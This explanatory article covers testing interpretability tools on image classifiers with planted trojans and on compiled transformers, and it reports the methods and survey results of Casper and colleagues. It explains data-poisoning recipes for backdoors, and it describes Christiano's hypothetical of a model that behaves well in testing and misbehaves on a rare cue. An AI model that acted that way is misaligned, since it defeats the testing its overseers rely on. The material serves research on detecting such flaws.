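# Planted trojans and compiled transformers as tests of interpretability tools

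## Why interpretability tools need models with known answers

Interpretability research in machine learning tries to explain, in terms people can follow, how a trained AI system turns inputs into outputs. An interpretability tool is a procedure, usually software, that produces such an explanation. One tool might mark the pixels a model relied on, while another might diagram the parts of a model that do a given job. Researchers want these tools because a good test score is weak evidence about how a model reached its answers. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) noted in *Toward Transparent AI* that test sets often miss both the harmful biases a model has picked up and the kinds of input it will receive only in use.

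An interpretability tool's explanations are hard to check because nobody knows the right explanation for an ordinary network. By 2023, two groups had proposed testing the tools on models with a ground truth, which is a correct answer about what the model does or how it does it that researchers know because someone put it there. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, hid trojans in a network that labels images. A trojan is a planted behaviour in which a specific trigger in the input, such as a small patch, causes an unexpected output. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns readable programs into the weights of a transformer.

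### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. An image classifier is a network that takes in the pixels of a picture and gives a score to each label on a fixed list. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained an eight-layer classifier to tell birds from dogs, and it got 94 per cent of its test photographs right. Nobody programmed it to look for beaks or ears, and nobody could tell from a glance at its weights whether it did. This is normal. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

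A transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back to it. Attention heads move information between positions, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model has to produce the next word at the position of "is". An attention head might bring information about France to that position, and an MLP layer might then turn "France" and "capital" into "Paris". A real model may well do it some other way, and interpretability research tries to find out which.

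A feature is a property of the input that a network responds to, and it is often not one a person would choose. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. In one case, researchers traced a circuit that detects curves in an image classifier, then supported their account by replacing the learned parts with simple ones they had written by hand.

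### How a convincing explanation can be wrong

The most common tools for image classifiers are feature attribution methods, which mark the parts of an input that mattered most for the output, usually as a heat map over the image. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, describe a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays supplied by a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre. If the cancer centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images, the network can score well by detecting the timestamp. The heat map could still highlight the tumour, and reassure a doctor, if the tool failed to detect that the network was using the timestamp. Comparing the network's output with and without the timestamp would show whether the network uses it, but only someone who had already thought of timestamps would run that test,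 and the tool is meant for cases nobody has thought of.

There is good evidence that heat maps go wrong in this way. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, describe an earlier experiment in which researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. Some attribution methods still produced maps that looked identical to the originals, so those maps cannot have depended much on anything the network had learned. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives a proof about attribution methods that are linear and "complete" (the scores add up to the change in output from some baseline). For these methods, a score of zero need not mean that the model ignores the feature, and a positive score need not mean that increasing the feature raises the output.

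Proposed circuits can also mislead. To find one, researchers often copy internal values from one run of a model into another. They might take values from a run on "the capital of Italy is", insert them into a run on "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, the component carries something that differs between the two prompts. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the swap gives no information about what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city. A diagram built from such swaps can therefore look complete but leave out part of the mechanism. Careful work can also be wrong. Lindner and colleagues cite induction heads, a type of attention head that researchers had credited with letting transformers learn from patterns earlier in their input. Later researchers had to modify that account before it adequately explained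 even small models.

Asking whether an explanation sounds sensible doesn't help much either. Someone asked how a small transformer does modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) would probably guess something like carrying digits. The transformer that researchers analyzed had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which they understood only in retrospect.

### The complaint of 2022 and 2023

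Räuker and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works on tools for studying the inside of networks and concluded that the state of the field was "largely unproductive". In their view, such tools "generate hypotheses - not conclusions", and too many papers stopped at the hypothesis. They gave the example of a tool that constructs an image to excite a single neuron. The weakest way to evaluate it is for a researcher to look at the image and say that it resembles some object. A somewhat better test is whether the neuron responds more to pictures containing the object than to pictures without it. Räuker and colleagues wanted evidence that a tool helps an engineer do something, such as find or repair a fault, and they found that engineers seldom used these tools. They also objected that papers tended to highlight individual successes, even though several methods were known to work in only a fraction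 of cases. One of the remedies they proposed was a benchmark in which people use a tool to rediscover flaws that an adversary has implanted in a model.

Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey and was then a doctoral student at MIT, took the argument further in a twelve-part series of blog posts that began on 9 February 2023 with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*. Casper argued that judging tools by intuition lets errors through and also rewards methods that explain simple mechanisms, because people grasp those easily. To get an unbiased sense of the field, he looked at all four papers with "interpretability" in their titles at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, a leading AI meeting. He judged that none tested its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he said he saw interpretability mainly as a way to find and fix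 bugs, and that the field was not reliably producing tools for doing so.

Four papers are a small sample, and Casper was hardly a neutral judge, since he was building a benchmark of his own. He did think highly of causal scrubbing, a procedure for testing whether a proposed account of a network's internal connections holds up, though he warned of pitfalls. But other researchers reached much the same diagnosis. Lindner and colleagues saw little consensus on how to evaluate interpretability, and they compared research in the field to inventing a microscope lens without ever being able to point it at a familiar shape. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues, with Casper among some thirty authors, repeated that researchers commonly mistake hypotheses for conclusions. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, still found many explanations of internal mechanisms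 too loose to disprove.

Casper proposed that a test should measure whether a tool helps people do something useful with a model, and he saw three kinds of use:

- **Predicting behaviour on new inputs.** A person uses the tool to say in advance how the model will handle inputs that nobody has tried.
- **Guiding edits.** A person uses the tool to decide what to change inside the model. If a neuron seems to detect dogs, for example, removing it should damage the network's handling of dogs.
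- **Replacing the system.** A person understands the model well enough to discard it and use a simpler, reverse-engineered system for the same task.

Trojans test whether a tool helps people predict what a network will do. Someone who has identified a patch as the trigger can predict which new pictures the network will get wrong, which an ordinary test set would not reveal because it contains no such patch. Compiled transformers come closest to testing whether an explanation can replace the network, because the right answer is a program that could do so. Lindner and colleagues also suggest measuring how well researchers understand a learned model by replacing parts of it with compiled parts. The fit with these tests is loose, however, because by Casper's standard it matters whether a tool has done something an engineer needed. A tool that recovers a program its testers already had has not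 yet done that, although it has shown that it can be accurate.

### Earlier tests with known answers

Both proposals had precedents. Yang and Kim pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene, then used the same pictures to train one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object classifier's accuracy fell from 91 per cent to chance, while the scene classifier's accuracy did not fall. A sound attribution method should therefore give the object's pixels more weight in the object classifier than in the scene classifier. The design establishes only relative importance, not how much either classifier uses any given pixel.

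Adebayo and colleagues planted a false clue by training a network on pictures in which every bird appeared against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network could then tell sky from bamboo 97 per cent of the time with no animal in the picture. The heat maps picked out the backgrounds, but they were much less useful for detecting another planted fault, wrongly labelled training pictures, because they looked similar whether the label was right or wrong. In a study with 54 participants, people shown heat maps relied mainly on the model's predictions to decide whether it was defective. A follow-up by Adebayo and co-authors, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), concluded that such methods can confirm a false clue that someone already suspects but seem to work poorly on one that nobody expects.

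Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained on the birds and dogs could reach high accuracy from the background alone, the animal alone or both, so the planted clue did not settle what a network relied on. To fix this, they weakened the link between the original clues and the labels. In a task with two classes, they kept each label with probability *r* and flipped it otherwise, then added a mark, such as a watermark, that matched the new label. A network that ignores the mark can expect an accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*), which is 50 per cent when *r* = 0.5, so any network that does clearly better must be using the mark. They trained 100 networks with *r* = 0.5 and examined the 70 that scored above 95 per cent. None of the five attribution methods they tried consistently put nearly all its attribution on the altered region. SHAP, the best of them, put 69 per cent there on average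 when the region covered 40 per cent of the image. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) later argued that designed data can never guarantee that a network uses all of the intended features and no others, and they set the network's weights by hand instead.

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested a wider range of planted faults. They compared 24 faulty image classifiers with 12 normal ones to see whether five visualisation methods produced noticeably different pictures for the faulty networks. The methods nearly always detected faults that also lowered ordinary test accuracy, but they often missed subtler ones, and none detected any of the networks trained without any pictures from one class. One method flagged all six trojaned networks, while another flagged only one.

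In 2021, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed turning this kind of exercise into a contest using language models, which he called the auditing game. An attacker plants a flaw in a model, an auditor who sees only the altered model tries to find and describe it, and a judge who knows what the attacker did scores the description. Hubinger thought that most interpretability work had shown tools at their best, and he wanted to test what they miss. One reader objected that language models have many faults nobody planted, so an auditor could report a real fault and still fail to find the attacker's. Hubinger agreed that the game would have to deal with this.

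Casper and colleagues propose planting bugs in models and testing whether interpretability tools help people find them. Lindner and colleagues would instead test whether the tools can recover mechanisms that are already fully known. Sceptics doubt that either test is a good measure of a tool, because success on a small problem the testers made themselves may reveal little about how the tool would perform on networks that learned their own mechanisms.

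## The case for testing tools on planted trojans

A classifier that labels any picture containing a certain smiley sticker as "bullfrog" will score just as well as a sound one on a test set without stickers. Casper and colleagues start from this limit of test sets. They add that a test set can reward a fault, since a network that has learned a bias in its training pictures does better on test pictures with the same bias. Interpretability tools might show how a network will behave on inputs unlike any its developers have collected. Casper and colleagues see much of the tools' unique value in this, but they knew of comparatively few cases in which a tool had uncovered a previously unknown bug.

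They partly blame the tools' dependence on datasets. A heat map shows how a network handled one picture, so it can help only with faults that appear in pictures the user already has. The user could perhaps learn as much by looking directly at the network's mistakes on those pictures. Feature synthesis methods instead construct new inputs that produce a chosen output, such as a picture that the network labels "bullfrog", without needing a dataset that contains such inputs. But researchers had no clear and consistent way to tell which of these methods worked.

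Casper and colleagues used trojans to compare interpretability tools because a trojan resembles the faults that engineers most need help with, but researchers already know what the tools should find. They first released the work in February 2023 as *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* and retitled it for that year's NeurIPS conference.

### Why trojans make a useful test

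The usual way to plant a trojan is data poisoning, which means altering or relabelling a small share of the training examples. The documentation for TrojAI, a research programme on detecting trojans, gives the example of an attacker who targets a network that learns to read traffic signs. The attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, labelled as speed-limit signs. If a self-driving car later uses the network, anyone can make the car run through a stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on the sign. By Casper and colleagues' standard, a tool can produce a valid interpretation if it helps someone work out that yellow squares are the trigger.

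As alternatives, Filan suggested testing whether a tool can predict how well a language model will do at mathematics, or whether it helps people distil a network into a smaller one. Casper liked these ideas but gave three reasons for choosing trojans. The right answer is known and easy to check. Trojans are convenient because a researcher can attach almost any trigger to almost any output. Finding them is also similar to a task engineers already have, because ordinary networks pick up misleading associations from their data too.

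Casper also had in mind a more serious fault that worries some AI safety researchers, in which a system behaves well throughout testing and then misbehaves when it meets some rare cue. In an example that Casper credited to the researcher Paul Christiano, a model misbehaves only after it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody can factor it. No tester could produce that input, but someone who could read the model's internals might find the part that checks for it. Casper told Filan that such a fault differs from a trojan mostly in practical ways, but he conceded that tools that search for inputs would probably miss the most insidious failures. The benchmark mainly tests tools of that kind, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a tool could handle cases like Christiano's.

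Lin, Lee and Celik had already used triggers as an answer key in *What Do You See?* (2020). They planted trojans in 36 image classifiers and checked whether seven attribution methods highlighted the trigger in images that contained it. They drew a box around the highlighted area of each heat map and measured its overlap with the trigger. They also restored the original pixels inside the box to see whether the network returned to the correct label. Only one method could uncover the whole trigger.

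Casper and colleagues ran a similar test on 16 attribution methods. They used only patches, because they knew exactly which pixels a patch covered. For each picture they made a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, then correlated the mask with the heat map. A map that highlights only the patch scores close to 1, and a map unrelated to the patch scores about 0. They also scored an edge detector for comparison, a simple filter that highlights outlines without using the network. But in this test the tool gets a picture with the trigger in it, which an engineer looking for an unknown fault would not have. Casper told Filan that he was more excited by the part on feature synthesis, where the tools get no such picture. As far as he knew, nobody had benchmarked synthesis methods this way before.

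Filan doubted that synthesis methods should find trojans at all. Suppose that 1 per cent of the pictures labelled "dog" in a training set are of his face. A tool that looks for whatever most strongly makes the network answer "dog" ought to draw a dog rather than his face. Casper agreed, but replied that these methods at least have a chance of finding faults outside the data. He added that the better ones build their pictures with an image generator trained on real photographs, which makes the results easier to recognise. The generator also restricts them to things that resemble its training pictures, so they may miss stranger triggers. Several of the methods in the benchmark partly avoid Filan's problem by looking for something that changes the label when added to a picture of something else. Even so, a tool that draws a small bullfrog may have found a real way to make the network answer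 "bullfrog", and the benchmark would not count this as a success.

### Why people can recognise the triggers

Casper and colleagues chose a varied set of triggers that members of the public would recognise at a glance, including a strawberry, a clownfish and a donut. They wanted to evaluate tools that help people oversee networks, and a person can confirm that a tool has found a trigger only if they can recognise it. Security researchers, by contrast, worry most about triggers that people cannot see, such as a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, because an attacker wants the trojan to stay hidden.

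In the interview with Filan, Casper called this "a matter of convenience" and acknowledged that pasting a cartoon onto a photograph, or repainting the whole photograph, produces pictures unlike those in which a real fault would normally show up. He thought a benchmark with invisible triggers would be worthwhile, but it would need an automatic way to compare a tool's output with the true trigger.

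### How the researchers built the trojaned network

Casper and colleagues started with ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They poisoned a small share of the training pictures and trained the network for two more epochs, or full passes through the pictures. This planted twelve trojans in the one network: four triggered by a patch, four by a visual style and four by an everyday object. They drew the target labels at random from the 1,000 classes, so there is no natural connection between a trigger and its label that a person could guess.

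**Patches.** The smiley trojan makes the network classify pictures containing a smiley emoji as bullfrogs. To plant it, the researchers pasted the emoji onto training pictures of all kinds and changed their labels to "bullfrog". They poisoned 1 in every 3,000 pictures with a patch. The patch measured 64 by 64 pixels and covered about 8 per cent of each 224 by 224 picture. They put it in a random place each time, varied its colours and added random noise, so that the network never trained on exactly the same patch twice. They also blurred its edges, because photographs seldom have the sharp borders of a pasted square, and the network might have learned to respond to those borders instead of the smiley. When they added the smiley to validation pictures, which the network had not trained on, the network classified 95.8 per cent of them as bullfrogs.

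**Style trojans** rely on style transfer, which repaints one picture in the colours and textures of another while roughly keeping its shapes. The researchers repainted training pictures in the style of elephant skin and labelled them "ice cream". The poisoning rate was again 1 in 3,000. Style transfer is hard to control. Casper told Filan that it sometimes wipes out most of what was in the picture and sometimes barely changes it. The network still learned the association, and the elephant-skin trojan worked every time in validation.

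For the natural-feature trojans, the researchers changed only the labels. For one trojan, they used an existing object detector to find training pictures that contained a fork, and relabelled those pictures "cicada". None of the four objects they used was one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They adjusted the detector's threshold so that each trojan changed about 1 in 1,500 labels, which is more than 800. The fork trojan worked only 30.8 per cent of the time. Casper attributed this to the detector's mistakes and to real forks appearing in many shapes, positions and angles.

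Casper and colleagues consider the natural-feature trojans perhaps the most realistic of the three types, because any network trained on ImageNet will learn to associate forks with food in much the same way. But these trojans fit the argument about test sets less well, because forks turn up in ordinary photographs. If forks are as common in the 50,000 validation pictures as among the relabelled training pictures, about 33 validation pictures would contain one, and the network would label about ten of those "cicada". An engineer who looked through the pictures the network wrongly labelled "cicada" might notice the forks without any interpretability tool, but could not find the smiley or the elephant skin that way.

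The researchers also wanted to imitate faults that arise from a combination of features, so they made half of the patch and style trojans "class universal", meaning the trigger works only on pictures of one source class. For example, a green star on a wallet makes the network classify the picture as an orangutan. To keep the network from learning that any star means an orangutan, they also added the star to one picture of something else for every wallet they poisoned, and left that picture's label unchanged. The other trojans are "universal" and work on pictures of anything. The table lists all twelve, with the success rates that Casper and colleagues measured on validation pictures.

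| Trigger | Type | Works on | Network answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any picture | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any picture | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any picture | Vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any picture | Ice cream | 100% |
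| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin monkey | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any picture | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any picture | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any picture | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Any picture | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The network also held four more natural-feature trojans, whose triggers the researchers kept secret for a later competition. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) revealed in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. These trojans were even weaker overall, with success rates from 17.6 to 40 per cent.

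The network's accuracy on clean validation pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points after the poisoning. An engineer who could compare it with the original network might notice the drop and suspect a problem, but couldn't tell from the drop alone that the cause involved smileys or elephant skin.

### How the benchmark scores a tool

In keeping with Casper's standard of usefulness, Casper and colleagues measured whether each tool's pictures helped people do a job, rather than asking people whether the pictures looked like good explanations. Later work has strengthened the case against judging by appearances. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, notes that even causal analyses, like heat maps, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In the trojan benchmark, people still judge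 what a picture looks like, but the researchers know the trigger and can tell whether the judgement is correct.

Each synthesis method started from the trojaned network and the target label. The label is a large hint, since an engineer with no suspicions would have 1,000 labels to check. The researchers generated 100 pictures with each method for each trojan and kept the ten that did best by the method's own measure. They then showed people the ten pictures and asked which of eight options the pictures resembled. The options were images for patch and style trojans, and words for natural-feature trojans. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

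Nine of the ten surveys each showed pictures from a single method, and the tenth combined the pictures from all nine. A hundred people took each survey, and nobody took more than one, because they might have carried answers over from one method to the next. Every survey had twelve questions about trojans and a thirteenth with an obvious answer, which the researchers used to exclude people who were not paying attention. With 100 answers to a question, the standard error of the percentage correct is at most 5 points, so small differences between two methods on a single trojan are weak evidence that one is better.

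The researchers aimed for moderate difficulty by choosing wrong options that resembled the trigger in colour or meaning, but some questions are harder than others. The seven alternatives to "donut" are all baked goods, including a croissant and a cupcake. The alternatives to "fork" include a car, a laptop and a stapler, but no other cutlery. A vague picture of something metallic with a handle might therefore be enough to identify the fork, but one of something round and brown would not be enough to identify the donut.

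Multiple choice can also make a method look better than it is. Casper and colleagues suspect that some people who saw little more than noise picked the right answer because the noise happened to look more like that option than the others. The surveys can also make a method look worse than it is, because the participants were English-speaking adults who do online tasks for pay, and nobody told them how the methods worked. One method's pictures for the fork trojan showed something like a pile of spaghetti in front of grey stripes, and people tended to answer "bowl". Casper told Filan that he would probably have said "fork", because he knew from experience that stripes often matter in such pictures. He expected people familiar with the tools to do better in general, and thought the survey results were probably a lower bound on what the tools can do.

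Surveys of this size are expensive, so the researchers also tried an automatic substitute. CLIP is a model that converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers in such a way that a picture and a fitting caption end up close together. They used it to compare each synthesised picture with each of the eight options. If *s*₁ to *s*₈ are the similarities and *c* is a fixed constant, CLIP's confidence in option *k* is

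exp(*c* *s*ₖ) / [exp(*c* *s*₁) + … + exp(*c* *s*₈)].

CLIP's confidences in the eight options add up to 1. For most methods, the score was CLIP's average confidence in the correct option across the ten pictures. Two methods draw a different neuron in each picture, and most of those neurons may be unrelated to the trojan, so for these the researchers used only the picture CLIP was most confident about. People did better than CLIP and were more consistent, and Casper and colleagues concluded that human trials should remain the standard until automatic scoring improves.

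## What the trojan tests found

Most feature attribution methods did little better than the simple edge detector, even though every picture they received contained the trigger. The best feature synthesis method received no such pictures, but people using it identified the right trigger in 47 per cent of their answers, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing.

### Heat maps against an edge detector

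Casper and colleagues ran each of 16 attribution methods from Captum, a public software library, on 100 pictures with a patch pasted in. They used two networks with the same patch trojans, the ResNet-50 and an older classifier called VGG-19. Ten of the methods use gradients, which measure how the network's output responds to very small changes in the picture. The other six perturb the picture by covering or replacing parts of it, then run the network again.

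The two approaches can give very different maps of the same picture. Suppose that a photograph of a teapot has the smiley on it, so that the trojaned network labels it "bullfrog", and let *f*(*x*) be the network's bullfrog score for picture *x*. The simplest gradient method, saliency, gives pixel *i* the value |∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ|, which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. Occlusion covers a small block of the picture with a plain colour, runs the network again, and gives the block the value

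*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with the block covered).

Occlusion covers one block of the picture at a time until it has been over the whole picture. The smiley patch has 4,096 pixels and is still a smiley if one of them changes slightly, so saliency may give most of them low values. Covering the eyes removes part of what the network responds to, so the bullfrog score can drop sharply.

Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Saliency, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling beat it modestly on average. In total, five of the six perturbation methods beat the edge detector at least on average, compared with one of the ten gradient methods, saliency. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion struggles with very small features, very large features and sets of features. Their test did not cover these cases, because every trigger was a single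 compact square, which is close to an ideal target for a sliding block. They knew of no earlier debugging test of attribution methods that had included occlusion, so they could not say whether its success was typical.

The scores are hard to interpret because a map has to fill the whole patch to score 1, even if the network relies on only part of it. If the patch covers 8 per cent of the picture, a map that highlights only a quarter of the patch, such as the eyes and mouth, has a correlation of just 0.48 with the mask. The edge detector is scored against the same mask, so comparing a map's score with the edge detector's is more informative than the correlation alone.

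Casper and colleagues wrote on their project website that some methods did better than the edge detector, "but not by much", and that this did not necessarily make the methods useless. Casper concluded more harshly in his MIT thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (February 2024), that most of them consistently failed to identify the triggers better than an edge detector. He had told Filan on the podcast AXRP (2023) that these failures were disappointing given how much work had gone into attribution. But he also thought the methods might help settle who is accountable for a decision. If someone claims that a hiring system rejected them because of their race, the question concerns one decision on one known input, and a heat map or its equivalent might help answer it.

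### How the synthesis methods build a trigger

Feature synthesis methods hold a trained network's weights fixed and repeatedly change a picture to raise the network's score for a chosen label. Without constraints, this tends to produce something like coloured static, which the network labels with great confidence but people can't interpret. Each method therefore restricts what the picture can look like. Casper and colleagues tested seven methods from earlier work and two of their own.

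TABOR comes from research on security, where the aim is to reconstruct the trigger an attacker used. It looks for one small pattern that would work like a sticker, turning many different pictures into the target label. If *m* is a mask with values between 0 and 1, and *p* is a pattern of colours, the method replaces each picture *x* with

(1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*

and adjusts both *m* and *p* until the network gives the target label. Penalties on the size of the reconstructed pattern keep it from spreading over the whole picture. TABOR's inventors had recovered triggers of a few pixels but had difficulty with larger and more complex ones. Casper and colleagues first reproduced the results for small triggers, then adjusted the method's settings for their own trojans. For the style trojans, they relaxed the penalties and let the pattern cover the whole picture.

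Feature visualisation produces a picture that makes one neuron respond as strongly as possible, without using source photographs. The neuron can be the output neuron for the target label, whose value is the network's score for "bullfrog". Casper and colleagues also tried neurons from the last layer before the output. To choose them, they ran the network on validation pictures, doubled each neuron's activation in turn, and kept the ten neurons that raised the target label's score most on average. This layer feeds the output through a weighted sum, so doubling neuron *j* adds *w*ⱼ*a*ⱼ to the score, where *a*ⱼ is the neuron's activation and *w*ⱼ is its weight for the target label. The method therefore selects the neurons that contribute most to the "bullfrog" score on a typical picture.

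Two methods produced the pictures for both kinds of neuron. The Fourier method represents a picture as a sum of broad and fine waves and adjusts the strength of each wave. The other method uses a CPPN, a small pattern-producing network that takes a pixel's coordinates and gives its colour. This method adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels, which favours smooth, connected shapes.

An adversarial patch is closer to what TABOR looks for. The method starts with a patch of random pixels, pastes it at random positions into different photographs, and adjusts it until the network gives them the target label. It also penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels to make the patch smoother.

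Robust feature-level adversaries are also patches, but they are made with an image generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. Casper and two co-authors introduced the method in 2021. The generator's internal activations determine what each picture contains. The original method changes those activations, not the pixels, so the patches tend to be made of recognisable textures and shapes. It produces one patch at a time. For the benchmark, Casper and colleagues added a version that fine-tunes the generator itself, which can then produce many different patches for the same label.

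Their other new method, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), shows the user natural pictures, because people often find synthetic ones hard to describe. Even when a synthetic patch looks like a fork, it may fool the network through some pattern that nobody has noticed. SNAFUE first makes ten synthetic patches for the target label. It then runs them and 265,457 natural pictures through the network and records each one's activations in the layer before the output. The network's last step treats pictures with similar activations similarly, even if they look different to a person.

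SNAFUE then compares the synthetic patches with the natural pictures, giving more weight to the activations on which the ten patches agree. If an activation has mean *μ* and standard deviation *s* across the patches, its weight is 1 − *s*/*μ*, or zero when *s* is larger than *μ*. Patches that fool the network more also get more weight. SNAFUE discards any natural picture for which the target label is among the network's ten most likely labels, then keeps the 300 that most resemble a synthetic patch. Finally, it pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs and shows the user the ten pictures that most increased the network's confidence in the target label.

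SNAFUE can find only what its collection of pictures contains, and it may miss some of that. When Casper and colleagues added the true patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE put the right one in its top ten for only two of the four patch trojans. It also sometimes returns pictures that resemble the target, despite the filter. In a trial on an ordinary network, they looked for pictures that would make the network mistake a hippopotamus for an Indian elephant, and SNAFUE returned pictures of African elephants. In other cases the ten pictures shared several features, such as brown animals and green grass, and it was unclear which features mattered.

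### What people recognised

The table gives the percentage of people who picked the right trigger out of eight options, averaged over the four trojans of each type. These averages come from the scores Casper and colleagues published for every method on every trojan.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
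| Feature visualisation, output neuron, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Feature-level adversaries, perturbed generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Feature-level adversaries, fine-tuned generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
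| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The combined survey scored 49 per cent, slightly more than the best single method, but the difference was not statistically significant. This score does not show how differently the methods performed on the same trojan. For every patch and natural-feature trojan, at least one method led 69 per cent of people or more to the right answer, but it was rarely the same method. With the perturbed generator's pictures, 98 per cent of people identified the fork. The fine-tuned generator, a variant of the same technique, scored 1 per cent on the fork and 100 per cent on the sandwich.

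Casper and colleagues concluded that engineers should build up a toolbox of methods instead of looking for a single best one. The results partly support this. Someone who knew which method to use for each trojan would have scored about 72 per cent, but people who saw all the pictures together did much worse. When people saw only the CPPN drawings of the output neuron, 97 per cent identified the smiley, compared with 70 per cent when they saw the pictures from all nine methods. An engineer facing an unknown trigger would similarly have a good picture among the others and no way to know which it was.

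The natural-feature trojans were the easiest to find, although they were by far the weakest. No method got more than 43 per cent of people to recognise elephant skin, the only trigger that never failed in validation. A method's ability to depict the trigger seems to have mattered more than how firmly the network had learned the trojan. A generator trained on photographs can readily produce something like a sandwich, and SNAFUE can return a photograph of one. The comparison is imperfect because the survey questions varied in difficulty.

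The three highest-scoring single methods were the three that Casper and his co-authors had invented. Researchers usually know how to get better results from their own methods than from other people's, though the people taking the surveys had no reason to favour these three. Casper's team ran feature visualisation with an existing software package. Some runs on inner neurons failed and produced only grey pictures, so the low scores for those versions partly reflect the software.

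### Why inner neurons and styles gave so much trouble

People identified 37 per cent of the triggers from CPPN drawings of the output neuron and 24 per cent from CPPN drawings of inner neurons. With Fourier drawings they identified 12 per cent in both cases, no better than guessing, so only the CPPN results are evidence that pictures of inner neurons are less useful. Casper and colleagues thought the network probably recognises a trigger through a pattern of activity across many neurons. Pictures of single neurons would then show fragments of the trigger mixed with unrelated features. They took this as a sign that studying selected inner neurons is a poor way to learn about a model's overall behaviour.

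The way they selected the neurons may have contributed. They chose the ten that most raised the target label's score on validation pictures, none of which contained smileys. A neuron that responded only to the smiley would have barely activated on these pictures, so it was unlikely to be among the ten. The result is evidence against this way of using inner neurons, but weaker evidence about what a search that started from the right neurons could find.

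No method was convincing on the style trojans. TABOR had the best average score, 27 per cent, but its pictures looked essentially like random noise, and Casper and colleagues suspected that its successes were coincidences caused by the multiple-choice format. The individual scores fit this suspicion, since TABOR scored 45 per cent on jellybeans and 3 per cent on wood grain. In five of the 36 style questions about single methods, nobody chose the right answer. If 100 people guess at random among eight options, the chance that all of them miss is less than one in 600,000, so people were not guessing at random. An uninformative picture can lead most people to choose the same option, which may happen to be right. A score well above the 12.5 per cent expected from random guessing is therefore not enough, on a single question, to show that a method found the trigger.

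Wang, Mei and colleagues give a technical reason why styles are hard for methods such as TABOR. These methods assume that the trigger is a fixed pattern, like a sticker, that sets off the trojan when added to any picture. The jellybean trojan has no such pattern, because repainting two different piggy banks in the style of jellybeans changes different pixels in different ways. Letting TABOR cover the whole picture doesn't help, since it still adds the same pattern every time. Wang and colleagues instead constrain the search using the network's internal features, where they observed that both fixed-pattern and style trojans correspond to a hyperplane, a flat boundary in the space of activations.

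CLIP did much worse than people. Its average confidence in the right answer ranged from 6 to 21 per cent, depending on the method, while people's scores ranged from 12 to 47 per cent. For the smiley, CLIP's confidence never rose above 15 per cent, although almost everyone recognised the smiley in the CPPN drawings. But for the sandwich, its confidence reached 95 per cent with one method. A model's confidence is not quite the same quantity as the share of people who pick an answer, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large. Without a reliable automatic score, it is hard to expand the benchmark beyond its twelve trojans, a small number for ranking nine methods.

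### The 2024 competition

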